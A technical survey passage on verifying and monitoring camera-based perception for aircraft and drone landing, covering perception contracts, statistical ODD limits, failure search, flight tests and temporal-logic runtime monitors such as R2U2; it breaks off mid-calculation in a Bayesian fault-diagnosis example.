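A proof can also leave out the images. A perception contract bounds the perception system's error as a function of the aircraft's true state, and the proof uses only that bound.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, and at each step its controller removes half of the estimated offset, so that $y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.5\,\hat{y}_t$. If the contract limits the estimate's error to $e$, then

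$$|y_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|y_t| + 0.5\,e.$$

With $e$ = 1 m, an aircraft that starts within 1.5 m is within 1.25 m after one step, and by the same argument it never leaves the 1.5 m band. With $e$ = 2 m, the bound after one step is 1.75 m, so the proof fails.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a prototype landing system developed with industry partners. The contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the perception system may return. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means the real system's estimate falls in $M(x)$ for all the states and environments considered. Correctness means the aircraft stays safe even if perception returns the worst estimates in $M(x)$ at every step.

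They build the contract by sampling states and lighting conditions, running the real perception code on simulated images and recording the estimates. One regression gives the centre of $M(x)$, and a second gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. They then replace the perception system with $M$ and compute every state the aircraft could reach. The proof succeeds if all of these states stay inside a series of shrinking boxes that lead down to the runway. If some fall outside, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and fits the contract again. If at some moment every reachable state lies outside the box, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

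The approach began about 2.3 km from touchdown, and the team varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of lighting conditions for which the proof succeeded. The set had an irregular shape. At one range of sun angles, glare spoiled the estimates in normal ambient light, but sun from the same angles compensated for dim light. The team checked the results with random simulations, and did the same for a drone that flies through a series of gates.

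| Case | Conditions | Runs | Runs violating the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Inside the proved set | 30 | 0 |
| Landing | Outside the proved set | 10 | 8 |
| Landing, wider range of starts | Reported counterexample | 30 | 30 |
| Drone | Inside the proved set | 20 | 0 |
| Drone | Outside the proved set | 20 | 19 |

The method evidently separates good conditions from bad ones, which is useful, but it is weaker as a guarantee. The theorem requires every estimate to conform, and only 92.4% of about 40,000 samples did. For the drone, only 72.4% did. In one of the 30 safe landings, the aircraft left the region that it supposedly could not leave. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%.

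Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution they sampled from stays the same in operation. A contract fitted to ambient light and sun angle, for example, does not cover a dirty lens. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note that nobody had investigated what such methods guarantee when the visual distribution changes. They propose collecting new runs in the new environment and calculating the probability that the old model still covers it. The safety guarantee then holds with that probability, so it weakens gradually as the environments diverge. So far they have shown this on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car, and someone must gather data in the new environment before relying on the system there.

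### Looking inside the network

Neither testing nor contracts examine the inside of the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, could provide a different kind of evidence. Valentin and colleagues trained a network to find runway corners and studied whether it relied on the runway or on incidental features of the images.

Their network divides each image into 256 patches and computes a list of 384 numbers for each. They found 512 recurring patterns, or "atoms", and a sum of up to eight of them approximately reproduces the list for any patch. They then compared how often each atom was active in images from four of the sources in *LARD 2.0*. They classed atoms with similar rates in all four sources as content, and atoms concentrated in one or two as style. Some content atoms responded to threshold markings and tarmac edges, while some style atoms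 responded to rendering artefacts and ground texture. They split the atoms at the median, so half were content, but that half accounted for 81.7% of the final layer's reliance.

A test score cannot supply this evidence, as the tank detector story illustrates, but the evidence is still indirect. A second network, trained without a pretrained starting point, had a similar content share (79.8%) but a median corner error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, so the share doesn't indicate how accurate a network is. The sorting also assumes that the four sources differ in every incidental feature that matters. If they all shared one, such as clear skies, an atom that responds to it would wrongly count as content. Disabling atoms to see how the output changes would be a more direct experiment, which Valentin and colleagues leave for future work.

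They also built an in-flight check from the atoms. It rejects an image if too few of the expected atoms are active. With 34 atoms, in about 96% of random pairs, the check scored a crop containing the runway higher than one with all four runway corners cut off. Detecting whether a runway is present is much easier than telling a good corner estimate from a bad one, and the result is little evidence of how the check would perform in fog or at night.

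### What is left for a monitor

The landing proof depends on conditions that can change in flight. The aircraft must start from one of the analysed positions, which is a simple check like the one on the approach cone. The light must be within the proved set, which has an irregular shape that separate limits on brightness and sun angle would not describe well. Each estimate must also be within the contract's error bound, but nobody can check this directly because the aircraft doesn't know its true position and needs the camera to estimate it.

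Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, avoid this by inverting the contract. Given an estimate $y$, they find the set of true states that could have produced it, $M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$, and control the vehicle as if it were in the riskiest of them. In simulated driving, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened the corrected runs by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to states missing from the inverted contract, which they had learned from data.

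A monitor can instead compare the estimate with other sensors, or with what the aircraft could physically have done since the last frame. It must also handle conditions that nobody thought to sample, for which there is no contract to invert. Cima and colleagues have doubts about monitors, but they count detecting out-of-distribution inputs as an essential part of their own approach and call it a runtime safety monitor. They want developers to quantify how often it misses such inputs. A test of $n$ independent cases with no misses can only bound that rate, too, at about $3/n$.

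## How are the limits of a perception system found before flight?

A monitor can check whether a detector is within its limits only if those limits are expressed as numbers. To find them, developers choose parameters that might affect the detector's performance, such as height or light, collect images across their ranges, and measure how well the detector does in each part of those ranges. They then draw a boundary around the part where it does well enough, and test that boundary on images they did not use to draw it.

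Each step can go wrong, starting with the choice of parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes sorting candidate parameters into scenery, environment and moving elements, and counts a domain as complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing. The list alone cannot show that nothing is missing. If nobody records whether the pavement has skid marks, for example, the measurements will mix marked and unmarked pavement, and no boundary drawn from them can separate the two.

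### How many images a limit needs

Suppose a detector must find at least 90% of the people on a landing site, and its developers test it in four height bands. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the lowest true detection rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.

| Height | People found | Observed rate | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 m | 290 of 300 | 96.7% | 94% |
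| 40 to 50 m | 285 of 300 | 95.0% | 92% |
| 50 to 60 m | 29 of 30 | 96.7% | 85% |
| 60 to 70 m | 240 of 300 | 80.0% | 76% |

The first and third bands have the same observed rate, but only the first meets the requirement with any confidence. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, the lower bound is the rate $p$ at which a result at least as good would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

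A detector that finds only 85% of people will find at least 29 out of 30 in about one test in twenty, but it would almost never find at least 290 out of 300.

On these figures, the limit should be 50 m. The two bands above it fail for different reasons. Between 60 and 70 m, the detector is too weak, since even the matching upper bound is only about 84%. Between 50 and 60 m, the developers have too few images to tell whether it is good enough, and more data might well extend the limit to 60 m. A limit set this way covers only the conditions in which the developers have shown adequate performance, and the region where the detector works may be much larger.

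The formula also assumes independent trials, but frames from the same flight are not independent. If the outcomes of any two frames from the same flight have a correlation of only 0.1, then 300 frames from one flight carry about as much information as 10 independent images. Ten flights of 30 frames each carry about as much as 77 independent images. Spreading the images over more flights, sites and days usually tightens the bound more than collecting more frames on each flight.

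Fresh data are necessary because, in a search over many conditions, some will pass by chance. Suppose the true detection rate is just under 90% in each of 1,000 combinations of conditions. A test at 95% confidence will wrongly pass up to 50 of them, which will then fall inside the boundary. A second test on new images would pass only two or three of those 50.

### Six parameters at once

Height is one parameter. The generic landing cone has six, and if developers split each into five intervals, they get

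$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

cells. At 300 images per cell, that comes to about 4.7 million images, all in one kind of light. The 110,000 images in *LARD 2.0* would supply seven per cell, if they were spread evenly. Four kinds of light and three kinds of weather would raise the number of cells to 187,500.

In practice, even short lists of conditions produce many combinations. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, counted the combinations for TaxiNet using 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks. This coarse division gives 6,144 combinations.

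Nobody tests every cell in such a grid, so developers have to make assumptions about the untested ones. The least demanding option is to draw the boundary around the data. Separate ranges for each variable do this badly because they can include combinations with no data. For example, if all the images from 50 m come from slow flights and all the fast flights were at 20 m, the ranges for height and speed still include fast flight at 50 m.

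A method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) follows the data more closely. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a small hill of height 1 over every recorded condition $x_i$. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the height of hill $i$ at a new condition $x$, the combined score is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big),$$

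which is near 1 among the recorded conditions and falls towards 0 away from them. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they hold back some of the recorded conditions and choose the value that wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of new ones, for example 10%.

They tested the method on data from a collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. More than 99% of the test points it accepted were inside that domain. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the inside points for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the domain. In another experiment, they removed a region from the data. The smallest convex shape around the remaining points wrongly included 55% of the test points from that region. The new method accepted 4% of them, and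 0.55% after the team marked the region as forbidden.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the boundary's main weakness, that it shows where data are dense and not where operation is safe. If a dataset holds thousands of dusk images and the detector fails on a third of them, dusk is still well inside the boundary.

### Searching for failures

If the concern is performance, developers can use the results of earlier tests to choose where to test next. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did this for a runway detector intended for autonomous landing. They varied the angle of the approach path from 1° to 7° and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, generated each view in a flight simulator, and recorded whether the detector missed the runway.

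A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the images tested so far to predict the chance of failure under untested conditions. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested points. Each round adds three tests: one where this uncertainty is highest, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. Early rounds give more weight to conditions that are common in operation, and this weighting fades in later rounds.

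After 333 rounds, the team had 999 images and 571 failures. Drawing 999 conditions at random from the expected mix of approaches would have produced about six failures. The 571 failures outlined several separate regions, so they are far more useful for drawing a boundary than six would be.

Since the search seeks out failures, 571 in 999 is not the detector's failure rate. To estimate that, the team weighted each point $x_j$ on a fine grid by how likely it is in operation, $p(x_j)$, and added up the weight of the points where the model predicts a failure:

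$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_j p(x_j)\,\hat{g}(x_j)}{\sum_j p(x_j)},$$

where $\hat{g}$ is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise. The answer was 0.0058, or about one miss in 170, and it settled after a little over 400 images. On an artificial problem with a similar failure region and a known answer, the method's estimate was within 1% of the truth, while four ways of spreading the same number of tests without guidance were off by 26% to 58%.

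The 0.0058 depends heavily on the assumed mix of approaches, as Moss and colleagues stress. They assumed that approach angles cluster around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. Under that assumption, a detector that fails on every approach steeper than 4.5° would fail on about 0.1% of approaches, but if the true standard deviation were 1°, it would fail on about 7%. The 4.5° boundary would be the same in both cases, so the failure boundary is a more robust result than the failure probability. Both results depend on the simulator, so the team suggests flying some of the points that are safe to fly and comparing the outputs. They also counted only missed runways as failures, so a detection with badly placed corners would pass.

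### Falsifying a whole landing

A search can also cover complete flights instead of single images. In falsification, a program looks for a run that breaks a formal requirement. Signal temporal logic (STL) suits this because it gives each run a margin that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. By changing the conditions to reduce the margin, the program can move toward a failure before it has found one.

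Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, applied the falsification tool Breach to a simulated light aircraft on the last 800 m of its approach to Ann Arbor, in Michigan. A neural network found the runway in the image, and conventional software located landmarks within it and computed the aircraft's position. Five requirements had to hold until the aircraft was about 5 m above the ground:

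- The forward speed stays close to 1.3 times the stalling speed, at most 5 knots below it or 10 knots above.
- The sideways speed is at most 3 knots.
- The aircraft never climbs, and descends at no more than twice the normal rate.
- It stays within a wedge around the extended centreline.
- It stays close to a 3° descent path.

The team first gave the controller true values with artificial noise added to one quantity at a time, and increased the noise until Breach found a violation. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position, 15% in distance and 2° in roll. The camera system's average errors were well below these limits, at about 0.3 m in sideways position and 4 m in distance. Landings that began on the correct path met all five requirements.

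They then started the aircraft off the path, on a grid of offsets up to 10 m in each direction. With true values, the aircraft met the requirements from starting points up to 6 m to one side, 7 m to the other, 9 m low and 8 m high. With the camera system, these limits shrank to 4 m, 6 m, 7 m and 6 m, which is about 40% less area. The edge of the safe region also became less clear, with passes and failures side by side. Some of the worst failures occurred when the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the image.

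A monitor can use this kind of result directly, because it gives the offset beyond which the whole system, not just the network, stops meeting its requirements. The evidence for these particular numbers is thin, because Breach had only five tries at each noise level. Five random tries without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, though a guided search should be more likely to find failures than a random one. The simulation also had no wind.

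The requirements deserve as much scrutiny as the search, because any error in how they define failure carries over to the boundary the search finds. With the values Shoouri and colleagues list, the wedge still allows the aircraft to be about 106 m from the centreline at the start of the runway, so meeting that requirement does not show that a landing is good. Most of the violations were of the limits on sideways and vertical speed. The team also checked the requirements against recordings of two real flights, and both flights violated the forward speed requirement, perhaps because the measurements were noisy or the limits were rough estimates.

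### Learning a rule the aircraft can apply

Knowing the conditions in which a perception system fails helps in flight only if the aircraft can detect those conditions. Torfah and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit, which had exposed TaxiNet's failures in 2020, to learn a rule that predicts failure from quantities a monitor could measure.

They simulated 500 taxi runs, varying the weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. From each run they kept only the quantities the monitor would be allowed to use. They suggest leaving out the camera image and the network's output, since a monitor should not depend on the component it is checking.

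Next they cut the runs into short segments and labelled each by what happened afterwards. They skipped the five time steps after a segment and labelled it safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten. The gap makes the rule predictive, so that an alarm comes early enough for something else to take over. A learning algorithm then fitted a decision tree, a series of simple questions such as "Is it after noon?" and "Is the sky clear?" that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". The team weighted missed dangers more heavily than false alarms in the fitting, which gave more false alarms but fewer misses.

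The first tree used weather, time and starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm under clear skies, which matches the problem with the aircraft's own shadow that Fremont and colleagues had diagnosed by hand. But with this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree's inputs did not describe these marks.

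The team added skid marks to the inputs and lengthened the segments to ten steps. The new tree raised an alarm after ten steps over a marked stretch. A stand-in for a human driver then steered back to the centre, and TaxiNet resumed control once the marks ended. The improvement came from a person noticing that skid marks were missing from the inputs, and more runs with the original inputs would not have produced it.

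In a simulator, a program can look up where the skid marks are. A real aircraft would need an up-to-date map of them or a second vision system to spot them, and someone would have to find that system's limits too. The evidence for the improvement is a set of example runs, with no rate of misses or false alarms. This kind of learning comes with a statistical guarantee that, given enough runs, the rule will very probably be right on most new runs from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore weakens under distribution shift, as the network does.

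A later version learns which of several controllers to trust. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, model the probability that controller $c$ breaks the safety requirement in context $\xi$ (a list of numbers for weather, time and so on) as

$$P(\text{violation} \mid c, \xi) = \sigma(\theta_c^\top \xi),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that produces a detector's confidence score and training sets the weights $\theta_c$. The monitor picks the controller with the lowest predicted risk, or a fail-safe if it can trust none of them. In two simulated driving scenarios this was safer and performed better than methods that ignore context. The theory bounds how much riskier the learned choice can be than the best choice of this form, but the form is restrictive. If time of day enters as a single number, the predicted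 risk can only rise or only fall through the day, so the model could not represent a detector that fails in the early morning and again at two in the afternoon.

### The DLR flight test

The work so far used simulators or stored data, but Torens and colleagues at DLR tested limits in flight. In October 2022, at the test centre near Cochstedt, Germany, they flew a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and used mannequins in place of people. They published the results in 2025. The detector was a small neural network trained on a public set of aerial images and on pictures from the team's earlier flights.

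Its ODD limits were 20 to 50 m, up to 10 m/s and 10° of camera tilt. All twelve flights followed the same waypoints over the airfield, and the team deliberately flew about half of them outside the limits.

| Flights | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the three limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on lens | Yes |
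| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward or back | No |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No |

The flights produced 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 objects in them by hand. Over all the labelled images, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51 at an IoU of 0.5. When the team excluded images from outside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

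The real flights show that the detector did much better inside the limits than outside them, but not that the limits are in the right place. The team had set them from training data and judgement, not from measured performance, and the flights did not test conditions around their edges. Inside the ODD, the team flew at 20, 30 and 40 m, and the next height tested was 80 m. The results would look the same whether performance dropped sharply at 45 m or stayed high until 75 m. There were also no flights at speeds between 5 and 15 m/s, and none with the camera mounted between 0° and 45°. Measuring how performance changes with height would require flights at 50, 60 and 70 m, with enough labelled people at each height for a useful lower bound.

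The gain from the monitor also depends on the mix of flights. The team deliberately flew half the flights outside the limits, which lowered the overall scores, and an operator who rarely flew outside them would gain less. Even inside the limits, the detector missed about one person in eight, and the uncertainty in that figure is hard to judge. If half of the 684 objects were inside the ODD and the sightings were independent, the lower bound on recall would be about 84%. But the images come from six flights over one site, with the mannequins in two arrangements, so the true uncertainty is larger.

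#### Monitoring the image itself

Limits on height, speed and angle cannot detect a dirty lens, so a second monitor computed four properties of each image, all scaled from 0 to 1. Brightness is the average grey level, and saturation is the average strength of colour. Entropy measures how widely the grey levels vary and serves as a substitute for contrast. If a share $p(i)$ of the pixels has grey level $i$, it is

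$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\log_2 p(i),$$

divided by its largest possible value, 8. The fourth property, edges, is the share of pixels where the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

The team computed the same properties for the training images and looked for cutoffs beyond which training data were scarce. Checking each property separately can miss unusual combinations, so they also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's four values lie from the training average, accounting for how they vary together. The detector should do better on the images that pass a stricter cutoff, but the aircraft will be without a detector more often.

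For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value fell. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01, and its lowest without the tape was 0.1. Any cutoff between the two would have separated all the blurred images from the clear ones.

A tenfold gap is convincing for blur, but the team chose that fault in advance, and counting sharp edges is an obvious way to detect it. The count might miss glare, or a smear over one corner of the lens, because plenty of edges could remain elsewhere in the frame. It might also cause a false alarm at another site, since a sharp picture of bare concrete has few edges. The team compared properties of images rather than images the detector got right with images it got wrong, so the result does not show how much blur the detector can tolerate.

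During flight, a safety switch marked the detector's output as trustworthy only when both monitors reported normal conditions, and the drone sent the annotated video to an operator on the ground. Neither monitor was connected to the autopilot. The higher precision and recall come from sorting the labelled images after the flights, so the test does not show whether an aircraft would have aborted a landing in time, or how it would have behaved while hovering near 50 m with the alarm switching on and off.

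## How does a temporal-logic monitor work?

When a drone hovers near its detector's height limit, a simple alarm can switch on and off with every gust. A temporal-logic formula can avoid this by setting how long the drone may stay above the limit. It can also require one event to follow another within a set time.

### Building the language

The monitor reads a trace, the time-stamped sequence of values from the aircraft. The smallest formulas are predicates, such as "height is below 30 m", which are true or false at a single step. "And" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\lnot$) combine them. "If $p$, then $q$" ($p \to q$) is short for "not $p$, or $q$", so it is true whenever $p$ is false.

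Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$), which refer to later steps. But these operators have no time limits. Aborting an hour after a person appears would satisfy "eventually abort", and no finite recording could show a violation. In *Runtime Analysis with R2U2*, Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier point out that requirements for air and space missions often assume, without saying so, that the event will happen during the mission.

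Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) makes the deadline explicit by giving each temporal operator an interval $[a,b]$ of whole time steps. Its main formulas are

$$\varphi ::= p \;\mid\; \lnot\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\land\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\lor\varphi \;\mid\; \Box_{[a,b]}\varphi \;\mid\; \Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi, \qquad 0 \le a \le b.$$

A formula is either a predicate $p$ or one of these combinations of smaller formulas. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) presents the temporal operators alongside their past-time counterparts, which apply backward from the current step instead of forward.

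| Formula | True at step $i$ if | Past-time counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i+a$ to $i+b$ | "historically" |
| $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ holds at one or more of those steps | "once" |
| $\varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") | $\psi$ holds at one of those steps, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i+a$ up to the one before it | "since" |

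Operators can be nested. Schumann and colleagues express "a pitch-up should cause the aircraft to climb within 5 s" as

$$\Box\big(\text{pitch-up} \to \Diamond_{[0,5]}\,\Box_{[0,2]}\,(v_z > 20\ \text{ft/min})\big),$$

where $v_z$ is the vertical speed. The inner "always" demands two seconds of uninterrupted climb, so a brief bump from turbulence does not count. It also changes the deadline slightly, because a climb that starts at the fifth second only qualifies at the seventh.

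### From an English sentence to a verdict

Take the requirement "whenever a person is detected below 30 m, an abort is commanded within one second", with ten samples a second. One second is ten steps, so the formula is

$$\varphi = (\text{person} \land \text{height} < 30) \to \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\text{abort}.$$

The word "whenever" in a requirement would normally call for an "always" around the whole formula. A monitor that evaluates $\varphi$ afresh at every step does not need it, because a single "false" means the requirement has failed.

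Suppose the aircraft is descending at 2 m/s and the detector reports a person from step 2 onwards. The table shows when each verdict becomes available, first for a run with an abort at step 9 and then for one without an abort. From step 10, the heights apply only to the run without an abort.

| Step | Height (m) | Person detected | New verdicts, abort at step 9 | New verdicts, no abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
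| 0 | 30.5 | No | True for step 0 | True for step 0 |
| 1 | 30.3 | No | True for step 1 | True for step 1 |
| 2 | 30.1 | Yes | True for step 2 | True for step 2 |
| 3 | 29.9 | Yes | None | None |
| 4 to 8 | 29.7 to 28.9 | Yes | None | None |
| 9 | 28.7 | Yes | True for steps 3 to 9 | None |
| 10 to 12 | 28.5 to 28.1 | Yes | – | None |
| 13 | 27.9 | Yes | – | False for step 3 |

At steps 0 to 2 the aircraft is still above 30 m, so the formula is true immediately. The one-second clock starts at step 3. The abort at step 9 settles the verdicts for steps 3 to 9 at once, because it falls within one second of each of them. Without an abort, the monitor could not reach a verdict for step 3 until step 13, the last step at which an abort would have been in time.

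The interval from 0 to 10 contains eleven samples. If an engineer counted ten and wrote $[0,9]$, the monitor would reject an abort that arrived exactly one second after the detection. The formula also requires an abort after a single frame with a detection, even if the detector loses the person in the next frame. If that is too sensitive, $\Box_{[0,2]}\,\text{person}$ requires detections in three consecutive frames, with the time limit for the abort starting at the first.

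### Looking back instead of forward

The same requirement has a past-time form. With $\mathbf{O}$ for "once", it is

$$\mathbf{O}_{[10,10]}(\text{person} \land \text{height} < 30) \to \mathbf{O}_{[0,10]}\,\text{abort}.$$

In words, if a person was detected below 30 m exactly ten steps ago, an abort must have occurred since then. Every value in this formula has already been recorded, so the monitor can immediately give a verdict for the current step.

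The past-time formula gives its verdict immediately at each step, but it raises the alarm no earlier than the future-time formula. In the run without an abort, the past-time formula is true up to step 12 and false at step 13, which is also when the future-time formula gives its "false" for step 3. The two formulas differ in what "true" means. At step 8 the past-time verdict is "true" because no deadline has passed yet, although a person has been in view for half a second with no response. An engineer who wants an earlier warning has to set a shorter deadline, such as five steps.

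### Measuring the margin

Besides a true-or-false verdict, signal temporal logic (STL) gives a signed margin, called the robustness value, that measures how close the aircraft came to breaking a requirement. Donzé and Maler (2010) developed this value for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, and Shoouri and colleagues used it in their search for failed landings. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) describes MLTL as a widely used subset of STL, which works with real-valued signals.

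The calculation starts by writing each predicate as $f(x) \ge 0$. "Offset is under 2 m", for example, becomes $2 - |y| \ge 0$, which treats an offset of exactly 2 m as acceptable. The robustness value $\rho$ at step $t$ then follows from the structure of the formula. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) gives the recursive definition:

$$\begin{aligned}
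\rho(f(x)\ge 0,\,t) &= f(x_t)\\
\rho(\lnot\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\land\psi,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{k\in[a,b]}\rho(\varphi,t+k)\\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{k\in[a,b]}\rho(\varphi,t+k)\\
\rho(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\psi,\,t) &= \max_{k\in[a,b]}\min\Big(\rho(\psi,t+k),\,\min_{0\le j<k}\rho(\varphi,t+j)\Big)
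\end{aligned}$$

"Or" takes the maximum. "Always" is in effect a chain of "ands", so its value comes from the worst moment, while "eventually" is a chain of "ors" and takes the best moment. "Until" requires $\varphi$ to hold from the current step here, but only from the start of the interval in MLTL, so the two definitions can give different results when $a$ is greater than zero.

Suppose an aircraft's offset over four steps is 1.2, 1.7, 2.4 and 1.5 m. The margins under the 2 m limit are 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.5 m. "Always under 2 m" has the value −0.4, because the aircraft exceeded the limit by 40 cm at the third step, its worst. "Eventually under 2 m" has the value 0.8. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive.

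The number is harder to interpret when a formula mixes different quantities. In the run without an abort, suppose each yes-or-no signal counts as +1 or −1. At step 3 the aircraft is 0.1 m below the 30 m limit, so "person and below 30 m" has the value 0.1, and its negation has the value −0.1. "Eventually abort" has the value −1. The requirement takes the larger of the last two values, −0.1. This looks like a narrow violation, even though the aircraft never aborted, because flying 10 cm higher would have made an abort unnecessary. Converting the height to feet would change the value to about −0.3. Engineers therefore have to scale the signals sensibly before they treat a small margin as a warning.

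Computing the value in flight can take few computing resources. For an "always" with no end time, the monitor only needs to store the lowest margin so far. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows that two stored numbers are enough for "eventually $p$, and $q$ then or later". Formulas with an end time need a record of the recent past, and *RTAMT* (2020), a monitoring library, limits "until" to finite intervals for this reason.

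### R2U2: a tree of small observers

R2U2, short for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, is a monitoring framework that began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013. It runs as ordinary software or on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Users have put it on drones, a sounding rocket and a small satellite, and NASA has applied it to camera-based centreline tracking.

Its compiler breaks a formula into a tree of simple observers. For the person requirement, the tree has three predicates at the bottom: "person", "height below 30" and "abort". An "and" joins the first two, a "not" negates the result, an "eventually" applies to "abort", and an "or" at the top combines the two branches. Each observer outputs verdicts, each paired with the step it applies to.

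The branches work at different speeds, so the faster one has to store its verdicts until the slower one catches up. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, calculate the storage in advance from each observer's shortest and longest possible delay. Predicates have no delay. "Not" leaves the delay unchanged, while "and" and "or" take the shortest and the longest among their inputs. An "always" or "eventually" over $[a,b]$ adds $a$ to the shortest delay and $b$ to the longest. The queue for observer $g$ then needs

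$$\text{size}(g) = \max\Big(\max_{s}\,\text{longest}(s) - \text{shortest}(g),\; 0\Big) + 1$$

places, where $s$ ranges over the other observers that feed the same parent.

In the example, "eventually abort" can take ten steps and "not" takes none, so the queue for "not" needs 11 places. The other six observers need one place each, for a total of 17. A deadline of ten seconds instead of one would raise the total to 107. In both cases, the engineers know before takeoff how much memory the monitor needs and the longest a verdict can be delayed. R2U2 also merges neighbouring verdicts that agree, so the seven "true" verdicts at step 9 take up one entry.

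*R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes a second observer for each formula, which outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every clock tick. It would output "maybe" from step 3 to step 8. The regular output also shows that the monitor is still running.

Kempa and colleagues adapted R2U2 for Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. The robot's control system could not tell a faulty position sensor in the knee from a real high force, so the robot froze until ground staff worked out which it was. The existing version of R2U2 was too large for the spare space on the FPGA that controlled the knee, so they redesigned it. On robot hardware borrowed from NASA, the new version distinguished the faults in real time without false positives.

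#### Filters below, probabilities above

Raw sensor values are often too noisy to use in a formula, so R2U2 can filter them before converting them into true-or-false inputs. It can also pass the verdicts to a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how likely each possible fault is given the symptoms.

Rozier and Schumann's example is a drone with a laser altimeter and a barometric one. Filters reduce each reading to "climbing" or "descending", and the inertial sensors provide a third estimate of the direction. Before any readings, the model's probability of being healthy is 70% for the laser altimeter and 90% for the barometric one. In the model, a healthy altimeter always shows the right direction, and a faulty one is right half the time. The inertial sensors are right 70% of the time, wrong 10% and inconclusive 20%.

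Suppose the laser altimeter shows a descent while the other two show a climb. If climbing and descending are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities of getting these readings are:

- aircraft climbing: $0.5 \times 0.7 \times (0.3 \times 0.5) \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5) \approx 0.0499$
- aircraft descending: $0.5 \times 0.1 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) \times (0.1 \times 0.5) \approx 0.0021$

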